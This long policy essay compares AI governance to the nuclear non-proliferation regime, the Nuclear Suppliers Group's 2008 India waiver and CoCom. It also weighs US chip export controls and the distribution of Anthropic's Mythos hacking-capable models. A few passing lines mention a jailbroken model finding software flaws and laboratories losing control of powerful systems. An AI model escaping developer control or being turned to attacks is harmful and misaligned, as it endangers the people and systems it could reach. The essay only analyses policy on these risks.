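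### The dispute over the nuclear analogy for AI

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that apply nuclear ideas to AI. One of the most ambitious works of this kind is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang.

Their plan, as Hatz summarises it, has three parts. Rival powers would deter each other from seizing a decisive lead in AI, because each could sabotage the other's most important AI facilities. Governments would keep dangerous AI away from rogue actors by controlling chips, protecting model weights and blocking misuse. The US would use AI to become more competitive.

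The controls on rogue actors fit Nye's argument most closely. A terrorist who used AI to make a virus could kill people in Shanghai as easily as in Chicago, so China and the United States would both gain from preventing such an attack. The plan for American competitiveness can't be justified this way, since China would gain nothing from it. Chinese readers might reasonably wonder which aim would prevail if the two conflicted.

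AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) rejects the comparison for three reasons. AI is a general-purpose technology, not a weapon. It needs no ingredient that governments can withhold as they withhold plutonium and enriched uranium. Its value increases gradually with performance, whereas even a crude, outdated atomic bomb changes how other countries treat its owner.

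AI's generality makes restricting it more harmful, because people lose its uses in medicine and education as well as in weapons. The article adds that training more physicists also makes weapons of mass destruction easier to build, yet governments don't control physics degrees the way they control weapons. But a physics degree takes years to earn and its holder can work in only one place at a time, while anyone can copy a model in minutes and run it thousands of times.

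The claim about ingredients is only partly right. Uranium ore is fairly common, but most countries lack the equipment and skill to enrich it. Pakistan and North Korea acquired both despite efforts to stop them. Advanced chips are also hard to make, and the article acknowledges that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates their production with machines from one Dutch company, ASML. It predicts that Chinese companies will eventually catch up. Restrictions on either technology mostly delay its spread, though the delay may be shorter for AI.

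The main difference between AI and nuclear weapons is that a model, once it exists, can be copied and sent to anyone who wants it. Sastry and colleagues, who favour controls on computing power, note in a 2024 paper covered by Hatz that publishing trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel. If 10,000 groups could run a dangerous model, and each had only a 0.001% chance per year of causing a disaster with it, the combined yearly risk would be about 9.5%, more than twice that of the nine nuclear-armed states in the earlier example. For this kind of misuse, the number of governments with frontier AI matters less than whether any developer publishes a model that can do serious harm.

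AI improves gradually, so governments cannot count its holders as they count nuclear-armed states. They first have to decide which abilities are dangerous, and then find out which models have them. In June 2025, AI Frontiers still called it uncertain whether AI would help unskilled people make weapons of mass destruction. A year later, Anthropic's Mythos 5 had provided clear evidence that a model's hacking ability could be dangerous. That is a good reason to restrict models with that ability, but it does little to show how dangerous other models are, or whether AI would make an attack with a biological virus more likely.

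Another gap is that governments do not agree on how dangerous AI is. After Hiroshima, no government doubted what an atomic bomb could do. Several authors in Hatz's review attribute the disagreement over AI to the lack of a comparable event. Ford suspects that some complaints about unfairness are excuses for getting the bomb. A warning of catastrophe can also be an excuse, so a government that uses one to ask others to give up something valuable should let them examine the evidence.

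### What the chip controls have bought

It is harder to establish whether restriction has made AI safer than whether it has slowed anyone down. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) finds evidence that US controls limit the computing power available to Chinese companies. But the controls did not stop the Chinese company DeepSeek from releasing a strong model far more cheaply than its American competitors. DeepSeek did this by using memory more efficiently and training on synthetic (computer-generated) data. Smuggling has also weakened the controls.

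DeepSeek's success shows that a shortage of chips does not guarantee that a rival will stay far behind. It does not prove that the controls failed, because nobody knows what the company would have built with all the chips it wanted. Kennedy's mistaken forecast likewise does not prove that the NPT worked, because nobody knows how many countries would have built nuclear weapons without the treaty.

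Anthropic's tests after the June 2026 order support the same conclusion, since a Chinese model could find the same software flaws as the jailbroken Fable 5. A ban on Mythos 5 might have achieved more, because its abilities were harder to match.

A delay makes the world safer only if someone uses it to reduce the danger. AI Frontiers similarly says that export controls in general give a country time, which it must then decide how to use. Developers could use the time to test their models and repair the software that the models can attack, or to build more powerful models sooner. Chatham House says the US policy is meant to slow Chinese AI and give America more time to advance its own. If America uses the time that way, the controls may hold back one competitor without making the others more careful.

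Chip controls could even make the remaining competitors less careful. In a 2022 study that Hatz reviews, Stafford and colleagues model a technology race and find that it is particularly dangerous when competitors are closely matched. If the controls give American companies a comfortable lead, those companies can spend longer on safety. If the controls only slow China enough to keep the race close, each side has reason to neglect safety, like the two racing states in the table. In the model, investing in safety can also increase the danger when it encourages developers to release immature systems sooner. This is theory rather than evidence about real companies, but it shows why having fewer competitors is not automatically safer.

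### Shared dangers and a rival's capabilities

One way to tell whether a control addresses a shared danger is to ask whether the country it restricts would want the same rule applied to everyone else. Most non-nuclear states would want that for the ban on new nuclear arsenals. For AI, the answer varies a good deal from one control to another.

| Control | Main danger | Would China gain too? |
|---|---|---|
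| Vetting everyone who uses models that are good at hacking or designing viruses | Misuse by anyone | Yes, if Chinese users can also qualify |
| Protecting model weights from theft | Criminals, terrorists and foreign governments | Partly: it gains from stopping terrorists but loses a chance to copy |
| A worldwide ceiling on training | Accidents and loss of control at any developer | Yes, if the ceiling also binds the US |
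| Chip licences for civilian buyers in China | China's military and economic strength | Mostly no |
| The November 2026 rule on rented computing power | The same | Mostly no |

A government may have good reasons to restrict a rival, and few people think a country must help to arm its enemies. But controls meant to hold back China have to be defended on grounds of American security, which gives Beijing no reason to accept them. Nye argues that nonproliferation also benefits the states it restricts, so a US official who calls the China controls nonproliferation is using a justification that does not apply to them.

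The official might answer that a Chinese laboratory could lose control of a powerful system and endanger everyone, so having fewer laboratories would be safer. That is possible, but an American laboratory could do the same. Without evidence that Chinese developers are more careless, the argument would support limits on both. It gives no reason to let one country continue rather than the other, and a Chinese official could use the same argument to ask the Americans to stop.

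Chatham House recommends a combination of controls, including limits on the computing power used for training, checks on who rents it, and restrictions on what people can ask a model to do. Each of these could be used to prevent catastrophe or to preserve the American lead. Checks on who rents computing power protect everyone if they are used to find people trying to make a virus, but only the American lead if they are used to find Chinese companies. To defend such checks as protection against catastrophe, the US would also have to apply them to a careless company in California.

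## The Nuclear Suppliers Group: the cartel charge and the exception for India

Governments that restrict nuclear exports also sell reactors and fuel, so buyers have long suspected that the restrictions protect the sellers' business as well as the world's safety. Developing countries were calling the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) a cartel within a few years of its first meeting. This is an entrenchment charge. In 2008 they gained another complaint, a selective-exception charge, when the group exempted India from its main rule even though India's nuclear test had led to the group's creation.

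### From India's test to the London meetings

India broke no treaty when it exploded a nuclear device on 18 May 1974. Sarkar (2012), in *India's Nuclear Limbo as a Normative Challenge to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime*, points out that India had never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and that the test-ban treaty it had signed allowed underground explosions. The US did have grounds for complaint, because it had sold India heavy water for peaceful purposes and had warned in writing in 1970 that it would not count any explosion as peaceful. Other exporters had no legal way to punish India, but they could change their terms for future sales.

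That June US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger admitted to Canada's foreign minister that American safeguards had been "lousy", according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014). His advisers offered him a choice between a large, well-publicised conference and a "low visibility" meeting of the most advanced nuclear industrial states. He chose the small meeting, which was easier to manage and included no buyers from the developing world.

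France was the hardest government to recruit. It had refused to sign the NPT, and its officials did not want to be seen in a "cartel" of nuclear haves. But it was a major exporter, and West Germany and Japan were unlikely to join without it. In April 1975 Kissinger assured French officials that the group would decide by consensus, leave existing contracts alone and keep its meetings confidential. The seven governments met in London a week later. The consensus rule later allowed a few small countries to delay India's exemption, and it still allows China to block India's membership.

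By the end of 1975 the suppliers had agreed on guidelines that required buyers to promise not to make nuclear explosives and to accept inspection of what they bought. The suppliers also agreed to show "restraint" in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. Canada wanted buyers to open all their nuclear facilities to inspectors, not only the imported ones. France called this "tantamount to imposing NPT obligations", and the US did not press the point. A buyer could therefore run an uninspected reactor of its own alongside an inspected imported one.

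President Jimmy Carter's administration took up the Canadian proposal in 1977, but France and West Germany still refused. The group had the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publish the guidelines in February 1978, partly to answer talk in poorer countries of a "secret cartel". The group then stopped meeting for more than a decade. It resumed after the 1991 Gulf War revealed how advanced Iraq's weapons programme was, and in 1992 it required inspection of a buyer's whole nuclear programme. France joined the NPT that year, so it no longer had a reason to object.

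The new rule changed little for most countries, because the NPT already required them to accept such inspections. It mainly affected India, Israel and Pakistan. Weiss writes that decades of lost trade significantly slowed India's nuclear power programme and hurt its other high-technology industries.

### Testing the cartel label

A cartel is a group of sellers who agree not to compete fully, usually by fixing prices, limiting output or dividing up customers, so that each earns more. Some of the evidence from the 1970s fits this description.

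The US was losing its dominance of the nuclear market when it proposed the group. Sarkar (2019), in *U.S. Policy to Curb West European Nuclear Exports, 1974-1978*, reports that France's share of the nuclear plants exported to non-communist countries rose from 5.5% in the late 1960s to 18% in the late 1970s, and West Germany's from 7.5% to 20%. A study for the National Security Council warned in December 1974 that the "loss of U.S. dominance" could let customers turn to suppliers with looser controls. The French and West German governments suspected that Washington really wanted to take back some of their sales. Kissinger's advisers expected France to favour restrictions on enrichment technology because new enrichment plants abroad would undermine its own investments.

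But the suppliers went on competing, and did not fix prices or divide up customers. In June 1975, during the talks, West Germany signed a huge contract with Brazil that included enrichment technology, and kept the deal despite strong American objections. France gave up more. It let the US pressure South Korea into cancelling the purchase of a French reprocessing plant, and later stopped authorising new sales of such plants, over the opposition of its own atomic energy commission.

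French and West German reluctance does not disprove the cartel charge by itself, since members of a real cartel often try to undercut each other. Nuclear companies' fear that the new conditions would drive customers away is better evidence against the charge, because a cartel's members hope to earn more per sale. West German companies needed foreign orders because protesters were blocking reactor sites at home.

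The NSG guidelines worked more like an agreement among airlines not to save money on maintenance than like a cartel. Such an agreement stops competition on one dangerous point and leaves the airlines free to compete on everything else. The NSG resembled a cartel more closely in enrichment and reprocessing, because restricting that technology kept the number of fuel suppliers small. A country that could not buy an enrichment plant had to keep buying enriched fuel, mostly from NSG members. The members had a serious security reason for this restriction, but they also profited from it.

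Iran, Brazil, Yugoslavia and other buyers argued that the guidelines violated Article IV of the NPT, which promises the fullest possible exchange of peaceful technology. In 1977 the Shah of Iran hosted a conference near Persepolis where developing countries and the nuclear industry both objected to American policy. The buyers' complaint doesn't depend on whether the suppliers want profit or safety, because if every seller imposes the same condition, a buyer can't avoid it by switching sellers. The group later partly answered the charge that buyers had no say by admitting some of its former critics, including Brazil, which now helps write the rules.

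### Collusion between superpowers

Scholars disagree about whether the nonproliferation regime as a whole is a voluntary bargain or a cartel of the powerful. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman 2015) uses a game-theory model to argue that it needs to be both. Some states want the bomb whatever others do, so a voluntary bargain would fail without coercion. But coercion takes so many resources that the superpowers could sustain it only if most states complied willingly. The two superpowers also had to act together, to share the burden and to keep either from exploiting the other's restraint.

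The superpowers had come to fear the spread of nuclear weapons partly because their own allies, France and China, became harder to control as they armed. The theory fits the records of the treaty's negotiation and a data set of how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply. It implies that the regime substantially reduced the number of nuclear-armed states, which earlier statistical studies had not found.

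The historian Leopoldo Nuti doubts the explanation for why the superpowers began to cooperate. In Maddux and Macdonald (2017), *Article Review Forum 68*, he argues that the Soviet Union cared mainly about keeping West Germany from getting nuclear weapons, and that both governments wanted to stabilise the Cold War once each could destroy the other. If he is right, the superpowers still colluded, but for a broader purpose than stopping the spread of nuclear weapons.

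In this model the superpowers protect their power rather than their sales. American records contain some direct evidence of that motive. A State Department paper of July 1974 cited the danger of nuclear war as a reason to oppose proliferation, but it also warned that new nuclear capabilities would give other countries a sense of independence, "diminishing American influence". Non-nuclear states could share the first concern but had no reason to share the second, so the entrenchment charge is stronger against the regime's political advantages for the superpowers than against its effect on reactor sales.

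### The waiver of 2008

President George W. Bush and India's prime minister, Manmohan Singh, announced a nuclear partnership in July 2005. Bush promised to change American law and to work with allies to change international rules. Congress passed the necessary legislation in 2006, and the IAEA's board approved an inspection agreement with India on 1 August 2008. India then needed an exemption from the NSG's rule that buyers must open their whole nuclear programmes to inspection.

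The waiver lists what India promised in return, according to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Text of the India-related waiver* (2008) and an Indian government statement reproduced by Outlook India:

- to separate its civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones, in stages
- to place the civilian facilities under IAEA inspection and sign an additional protocol for them
- not to sell enrichment or reprocessing technology to countries that lacked it
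- to bring its export controls into line with the NSG's
- to continue its voluntary halt to nuclear testing
- to work towards a treaty ending the production of material for bombs

India chose which facilities to call civilian. Its plan put 14 of its 22 power reactors under inspection by 2014 and left out the other eight. India did not promise to stop making bomb material in the meantime, and its halt to testing remained a policy it could change.

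Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland led the resistance at a first meeting in August. They wanted an end to trade if India tested another device, a ban on selling it enrichment and reprocessing technology, and regular reviews of its conduct. Almost half the group's members together proposed about 50 amendments, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation. India demanded a "clean" exemption without such conditions, the Arms Control Association reported.

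The group met again in Vienna on 4 September. The next day India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, issued a statement that repeated the promise not to test. The chief American negotiator, John Rood, said it gave the talks the "necessary reassurance and momentum", according to the Pacific Forum (2019). The statement contained little new, but it let hesitant governments say that India had made a public commitment. That night's talks ended at 2.30 am with Austria and Ireland still holding out over the consequences of a test.

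Private assurances dealt with some of the other objections. A diplomat told Varadarajan (2008) that the suppliers had assured one another that none of them currently intended to sell India enrichment or reprocessing equipment. Governments repeated this in statements for the group's confidential records. The objectors got part of what they wanted, but outsiders could not read the assurances and later governments could easily abandon them.

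The US also applied pressure, and Squassoni (2008), in *Missed Opportunity*, describes the group as giving in to "enormous pressure" from Bush and his administration. Smaller countries did most of the public objecting. China reportedly tried to block the waiver behind the scenes but did not stop the final decision. On 6 September all 45 governments adopted the waiver by consensus. Each could have refused, so they did consent, but Austria and Ireland would have had to defy the US almost alone.

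The waiver let suppliers sell India reactors, fuel and related industrial goods for its inspected civilian sites. It did not require trade to stop after a nuclear test, but the group would meet to consult if a member thought the circumstances required it. Arms Control Wonk (2008) warned that Indian officials thought they had secured lasting access to foreign fuel, while members of the group thought they could isolate India again if it tested. India has not tested since 1998, so the group has never had to decide whether to cut off trade in response.

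India has gained more from the fuel than from the reactors. It has bought uranium from countries such as Kazakhstan, Canada and Australia, but no American company has completed a power reactor there under the deal, partly because a 2010 Indian law exposed suppliers to heavy damages after an accident. If the US sought the waiver so that its companies could profit, it has not succeeded so far. Its stronger motive was to make India a partner against a rising China.

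Critics objected that imported fuel would free India's own limited uranium for bombs. *US Arm Twisting Wins India a Nuclear Waiver* (2008) argues that the waiver in effect added a member to the nuclear club without requiring it to sign the NPT. That overstates the legal change, because India is still not a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty. But India was allowed to keep part of its nuclear programme closed to inspection, while Brazil and South Africa had to open all of theirs to get the same trade.

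### Why India is still outside the group

The waiver gave India access to suppliers but no vote on their rules. Rediff reported that an earlier draft referred to India's "participation" in decisions on amending the guidelines, while the final version offered only "consultations". India has promised to follow guidelines that other governments can change without its consent, so the charge that outsiders have no say in the rules still applies.

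Membership would fix that. The US announced its support in 2010, and India formally applied in May 2016. Pakistan applied within days. At the group's meeting in Seoul that June, China and several other governments declined to admit India. China argued that the group should first agree on criteria for every applicant outside the NPT and then consider each country separately.

Later that year Rafael Grossi, an Argentine diplomat who had chaired the group, circulated a draft list of nine commitments for such applicants. The draft would also have barred a newly admitted country from blocking the next one. The group decides by consensus, so India, once admitted, could otherwise have kept Pakistan out permanently. Members never agreed on the list, and India's application has stalled.

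China's demand for common membership criteria helps its ally Pakistan and annoys its rival India. Common criteria are still a better principle than admitting one outsider because powerful friends support it. But China has not followed the group's existing rules, which makes its argument less convincing.

### Pakistan, Israel and Iran

China has built six power reactors for Pakistan, which has no NSG waiver. When China joined the NSG in 2004, it was allowed to honour existing contracts, and it claims that an earlier agreement also covers reactors announced years later. The US and other members rejected this claim because China had not mentioned those reactors when it joined. Russia had set something of a precedent in 2001 by sending India fuel under an exception for urgent safety needs, despite objections from nearly every other member.

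Pakistan thus gets from China some of what India may buy from any supplier in the group. The IAEA inspects the Chinese reactors, so they are not an obvious source of bomb material. But an exception that one seller makes for its ally is harder to defend than the Indian waiver, which at least required 45 governments to agree and India to make promises.

Supporters of the waiver point out that India had not sold enrichment technology, whereas the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan ran a network that sold it to Iran, Libya and North Korea. India's own 1974 test, however, had relied on imports meant for peaceful use. Pakistan says that Khan acted without its government's approval and that it has since tightened its controls. A supplier might reasonably doubt that Khan lacked approval and still accept that the tighter controls should eventually count in Pakistan's favor.

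Israel has no NSG waiver either, but the United States has favoured it by tolerating its undeclared arsenal since the late 1960s. The National Security Archive says that Kissinger acquiesced in the Israeli programme but took a more active approach to Pakistan's. Or Rabinowitz and Nicholas Miller, whose work is discussed in *Article Review Forum 68*, reply that the US tried hard to stop the Israeli, South African and Pakistani programmes, then pressed each country not to test or reveal its weapons. Julia Macdonald finds this persuasive but suspects the US would have been harsher if the three had been less useful to it.

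Pakistan has also benefited from American leniency. The US needed its help after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979. Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, said the US still objected to Pakistan's bomb programme but added that "we will now set that aside for the time being".

Iran differs from the other three because it joined the NPT and promised not to build a bomb. That justifies treating it somewhat differently from Israel, which made no such promise. Iran had also enriched uranium far beyond civilian needs. But this reasoning has the awkward result that a state that builds a secret arsenal outside the treaty keeps its allies, while a state that joins and comes close to building one faces inspectors, sanctions and, in June 2025, air strikes by Israel and the US.

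Diplomats argued over this at the NPT review conference in April and May 2026. The 120 countries of the Non-Aligned Movement nominated Iran as one of the conference's 35 vice-presidents, a ceremonial post, and the US called honouring a violator an affront to the treaty. Iran presented itself as the victim of "illegal military attacks on IAEA safeguarded nuclear facilities" (Sethi 2026, *Iran At NPT RevCon 2026*). Iran demanded that the final document condemn the attacks, and the US demanded that it name Iran. Both demands could be justified. A conference that applied its rules evenly could have criticised Iran's conduct and also said that no state may bomb an inspected site.

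### When an exception is principled

A rule that treats a country with a good record like one with a bad record is also unfair. Insurers charge careful drivers less, and by the same reasoning suppliers might reward a country that guards its technology, even if it has not signed the NPT. Refusing to make exceptions would also have left most of India's reactors without inspectors, so the waiver made everyone somewhat safer.

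It is harder to show that the group was rewarding conduct rather than friendship. Published criteria would help, if the group adopted them before it knew which countries would meet them and gave the same treatment to any country that did. Someone other than the applicant's closest ally should judge whether the applicant meets the criteria, which should also say what happens if it later stops meeting them.

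The waiver had some of these features. India's promises were public and mostly about things that matter for safety. But the waiver applied only to India and was vague about the consequences of a nuclear test, and the country that most wanted the exception led the campaign for it. Israel had circulated general criteria in 2007, hoping to qualify too, but the group did not adopt them.

A serious argument against general criteria is that every NPT member would then know it could leave the treaty, build a bomb, behave well for some years and get its trade back. An exception for one named country encourages imitators less. The group could limit the damage by restricting the criteria to states that never joined, but the result would again depend partly on what a government decided in 1968. Suppliers have to weigh that unfairness against the danger of giving members a reason to leave.

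### Chipmaking machines and Pax Silica

The closest thing to the NSG in AI is a much smaller arrangement among the US, the Netherlands and Japan. When the US restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, Dutch and Japanese manufacturers could still sell China some machines that their American competitors no longer could. The US persuaded both governments to adopt similar controls, which Japan did in July 2023 and the Netherlands that September.

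Nuclear exporters had the same worry in the early 1970s. Before the NSG was formed, a committee led by the Swiss professor Claude Zangger wanted common rules, partly so that no exporter would gain an advantage by being less strict. American equipment makers also had a commercial interest in restrictions on their rivals.

The cartel label fits this arrangement poorly too. The three countries do not fix prices or share out customers, and they have all given up sales. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced machines, got more than a third of its 2024 revenue from China, so it could lose a lot of money from tighter controls. The controls also encourage Chinese companies to develop machines that may one day compete with ASML's. A group of sellers trying to maximise profits would be unlikely to choose this policy.

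The charge that the controls protect a lead is much stronger, because American officials have given that as one of their aims. Under the NSG's rules, a country could buy a reactor if it opened its whole nuclear programme to inspectors, but a Chinese chipmaker cannot qualify for the most advanced machines by accepting inspectors. The arrangement also differs from Coe and Vaynman's model, in which two rival powers jointly restrain their own allies, because China is the target of the controls rather than a partner in enforcing them.

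In December 2025 the US launched a broader group called Pax Silica, which aims to secure the supply chain for AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Britain were among the first to sign its declaration. Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates also belong. India was not among the first signatories, and opposition politicians in Delhi criticised its absence. It joined in February 2026, during an AI summit in the city.

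India waited about ten weeks to enter Pax Silica, while its application to the NSG had been pending for almost ten years. Entry was faster partly because much less is at stake. The Pax Silica declaration is not binding, and signing it does not entitle a country to buy any particular chip. Washington also decides whom to invite without needing a consensus, which let India in quickly but leaves an excluded country with no standard to meet and no one but Washington to persuade. If membership later makes chips easier to get, the charge of selective exceptions will become much more serious.

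### Chips for the Gulf

Gulf states have gained access to chips by negotiating with Washington individually. The UAE and Saudi Arabia had needed licences for advanced chips since October 2023. In May 2025, during a visit by President Donald Trump, the UAE and the US announced plans for a data-centre site in Abu Dhabi that would be among the world's largest. That November the Commerce Department authorised G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, a Saudi one, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Both companies had to accept security and reporting requirements.

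The argument for these deals resembles the one for India's waiver. Supporters say a country that protects its chips from theft and resale has reduced the danger that justified the restriction, so continuing to refuse it chips would be pointless. G42 had also removed Chinese equipment from its systems under American pressure.

But besides offering security, the UAE promised to invest in American data centres as well as its own, and the two governments have not published the full terms. A government in Central Asia that faced the same licence requirement could not tell from the public record which safeguards would be enough, or whether it would also have to invest billions of dollars. In this respect the deals are worse than the 2008 waiver, whose conditions were public.

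The US has also applied the human-rights argument for the controls unevenly. American officials justified the restrictions on China partly by its use of AI to monitor citizens, but human-rights groups have accused the UAE and Saudi Arabia of spying on their critics too. The US can say that neither country threatens it militarily as China does, but that difference is relevant only if the controls are about war rather than surveillance.

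### Who received Mythos Preview

A private company made the first selection of who could use its most capable models. In April 2026 Anthropic gave roughly 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, which was exceptionally good at finding flaws in software. It withheld the model from the public because hackers could misuse it. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, the recipients, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, were to use the model to repair their own systems.

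Arun (2026), an Indian columnist, complained in *The Mythos Factor* that all the recipients were American except Britain's AI Security Institute. He counted only 40 recipients, but nobody seems to have disputed the overall pattern. He compared Mythos to a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of any government that could control Anthropic, and concluded that India must build its own frontier models.

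Anthropic soon proposed adding about 70 companies. The White House opposed this on security grounds, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). Officials also reportedly worried about whether Anthropic had enough computing power. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reported the company's reply that computing power was "not a constraint" and that it was discussing new partners with the government.

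On 2 June, after several weeks of such discussions, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company chose them based on how much damage an attack on their software could do. It estimates that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

Anthropic did not publish the list of countries. A Financial Times list, reported in Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners*, included Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, India, Japan, South Korea and eight countries in continental Europe. It included none in Africa or Latin America.

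The size of the possible damage is a relevant criterion that doesn't depend on alliances. It favours large companies in rich countries, because a power company in Ghana could never affect 100 million people, however badly its own customers needed protection. But users of repaired software benefit wherever they live. A Ghanaian bank that runs Microsoft's products is safer if Microsoft has fixed them, whereas a reactor in India does much less for people in Ghana. Partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, so the benefit to users was probably substantial.

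The bank would still depend on others to choose which software to check first. And a country that receives only the repairs learns little about how to use such models for its own defence.

Ten days after the expansion, the June order cut off foreign users, including those in India, from the newer Mythos 5, and the first organisations to regain access were all American, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Aakrit Vaish, an Indian technology investor, said the cut-off "completely changes things" for the debate over whether India needs its own AI, according to The Wire's *US Govt Asks Anthropic to Suspend Foreign Access to New Models*.

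European allies also had trouble getting access. Business Today (2026) listed the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, among the organisations granted access in June, but ENISA began testing Mythos 5 only in September, after months of talks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. That month Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first letting Britain's institute test it, though similar American organisations had received it. The institute had been the first foreign recipient in April, so early access to one model evidently didn't guarantee early access to the next.

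Anthropic has since moved closer to published criteria. From October 2026, organisations could apply for one of three levels of access through its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). They must prove their identity, describe their security work and confirm that they have the required protections in place. Individual researchers can apply for only one of the levels. The newest model, Mythos 5.2, is available through such programmes. Anthropic does not sell its services in China, so a Chinese hospital cannot qualify however well it guards its systems. But applicants in the countries Anthropic serves can now find out what they must do to qualify, which India could not find out in the NSG and a Central Asian government cannot find out for chips.

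### When a company chooses

In the nuclear trade, companies usually wanted to sell and governments held them back. Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, complained to Kissinger in 1975 about "crass business interests" that treated the spread of nuclear weapons as an insoluble problem and pressed ahead with sales. By contrast, Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview before any government ordered it to, and later had to argue with the US government for permission to share it more widely. A foreign hospital that wants such a model may now need approval from both the developer and the US government.

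A company can be a fairer judge than a government in some ways, because it has no treaty ally to favour and can correct a bad decision quickly without the consensus of 48 governments. But it also has commercial interests. Microsoft and Nvidia had agreed to invest in Anthropic before they received Mythos Preview. Both would pass any sensible test of importance because so many people use their products. Still, a company that chooses among its investors, its customers and their competitors should expect people to ask for its reasons.

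Excluded countries have fewer ways to complain about an AI company than about the nuclear suppliers. Iran and Brazil could accuse the suppliers of breaking Article IV of the Nonproliferation Treaty, because the supplier governments had signed it or worked closely with others that had. Anthropic has made no comparable promise to foreign governments. An excluded country can ask the US government to intervene, but the US government itself cut off access in June 2026.

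Competition may help such countries more than any right of appeal. If Anthropic refuses a British tester, OpenAI may agree. In September, OpenAI let Britain's institute test GPT-6 Astra before release. But competition also weakens any restriction that is needed. West Germany's 1975 nuclear sale to Brazil showed that one supplier's caution achieves little when another wants the order, and AI developers have no suppliers' group to agree on a minimum standard.

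Governments may agree among themselves whom to refuse, but AI developers that did the same could face an antitrust suit, since American law treats some joint refusals to sell by rivals as illegal. Developers could reduce that risk by agreeing on safety checks instead of naming countries or customers, or by asking the government to set the standard. Winter-Levy and colleagues (2026), in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, expect national security agencies to press for tighter limits if AI advances quickly and the best models stay well ahead of cheaper ones. They advise other countries to find something in the AI supply chain that the US needs from them, as the Netherlands already has with ASML's machines. Most of the countries missing from the Mythos list have nothing comparable, so published criteria would matter most to them.

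## CoCom: controls aimed at a rival

The US and its allies used CoCom, their Cold War export committee, to keep advanced technology from an adversary. They did not claim that the controls made everyone safer, and they promised their targets nothing in return. Under the Nuclear Suppliers Group, countries could qualify for sales by accepting inspectors, but CoCom gave its targets no such option.

### How the committee worked

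Officials met in Paris to negotiate the lists of banned goods, and each government enforced them under its own laws. Lind and Mastanduno (2025), in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, describe CoCom as a "gentlemen's agreement", kept informal because some governments wanted to play down their discrimination against the Soviet bloc.

*Economic Containment* (1992), a history of CoCom by the American political scientist Michael Mastanduno, distinguishes two policies. A government waging economic warfare withholds anything that would strengthen the enemy's economy, because a richer enemy can afford a larger army. A strategic embargo covers only goods of direct military value. Most of the allies preferred a strategic embargo. American officials often accepted that in calmer periods but pushed for broader controls after the Korean War began in 1950 and after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979.

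CoCom's decisions had to be unanimous, so any member could keep an item off the lists or block another member's sale. A government that wanted an exception to sell a listed item had to show that the item no longer mattered militarily or that the buyer was unlikely to use it militarily. In the 1970s, when relations with Moscow improved, there were thousands of exceptions each year. The Nixon administration let an American company, Bryant Grinder, sell the Soviets machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably helped them improve their missile guidance.

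The controls' military purpose could easily be used to justify restricting civilian goods. A 1976 report for the Pentagon argued that manufacturing know-how mattered more than finished products. It favoured controlling even ordinary commercial computers, because using them would give the Soviets the "cultural preparedness" to exploit advanced technology. That reasoning would make almost any modern product strategic, and in the 1980s the Pentagon still wanted to restrict personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop.

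### China, first worse and then better

The controls on China depended heavily on its relations with the West. After China entered the Korean War, the US led the creation of a sister committee, ChinCom, which applied stricter controls to China than to the Soviet Union, known as the "China Differential," according to Marks (2023). Members dropped the differential in 1957, when ChinCom merged into CoCom. They brought back a smaller version, covering 42 items, in 1969 to hinder China's nuclear tests.

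In 1985 CoCom's members agreed to process exceptions for China faster, according to the US National Academies. By then China had long since fallen out with Moscow and grown closer to Washington. It was still a communist state, and it now had nuclear weapons, which it had lacked in the 1950s. It had become more useful to the West without meeting any published standard.

### Can an adversary complain of a double standard?

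Most of the charges against the NPT fail when a target makes them against CoCom. The unequal-treatment charge holds only if the two groups don't differ in a relevant way, and hostility is a relevant difference if the purpose is to avoid arming an enemy. CoCom's members had broken no bargain with the Soviet Union, which had no obvious claim to a vote on what its rivals sold. They weren't hypocrites, since they never said that owning computers or jet engines was wrong. The entrenchment charge would have been accurate but revealed nothing new, because protecting a lead was the controls' declared purpose.

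Soviet civilians could still object that the controls harmed them as well as the army. That objection is about who is harmed by a conflict between governments, and it would be just as strong if every country faced the same embargo.

Some targets had a better argument under trade law. The US and Czechoslovakia both belonged to the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which forbade members to discriminate against one another. In 1949 Czechoslovakia complained that American export licensing broke this rule. The members rejected the complaint by 17 votes to 1, with three abstentions. The agreement lets governments restrict trade to protect their essential security, so the legal question is whether a control really serves security.

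### The allies' complaints

CoCom's own members had more reason to complain of double standards, because they had agreed to common rules and expected Washington to respect them. Their worst dispute was over a pipeline to carry Siberian gas to western Europe. After Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981, President Ronald Reagan banned American sales of equipment for the pipeline. In June 1982 he extended the ban to American companies' foreign subsidiaries and to European companies that used American designs under licence. CoCom had not banned the pipeline, so Reagan was imposing an American policy on companies whose own governments had approved the work.

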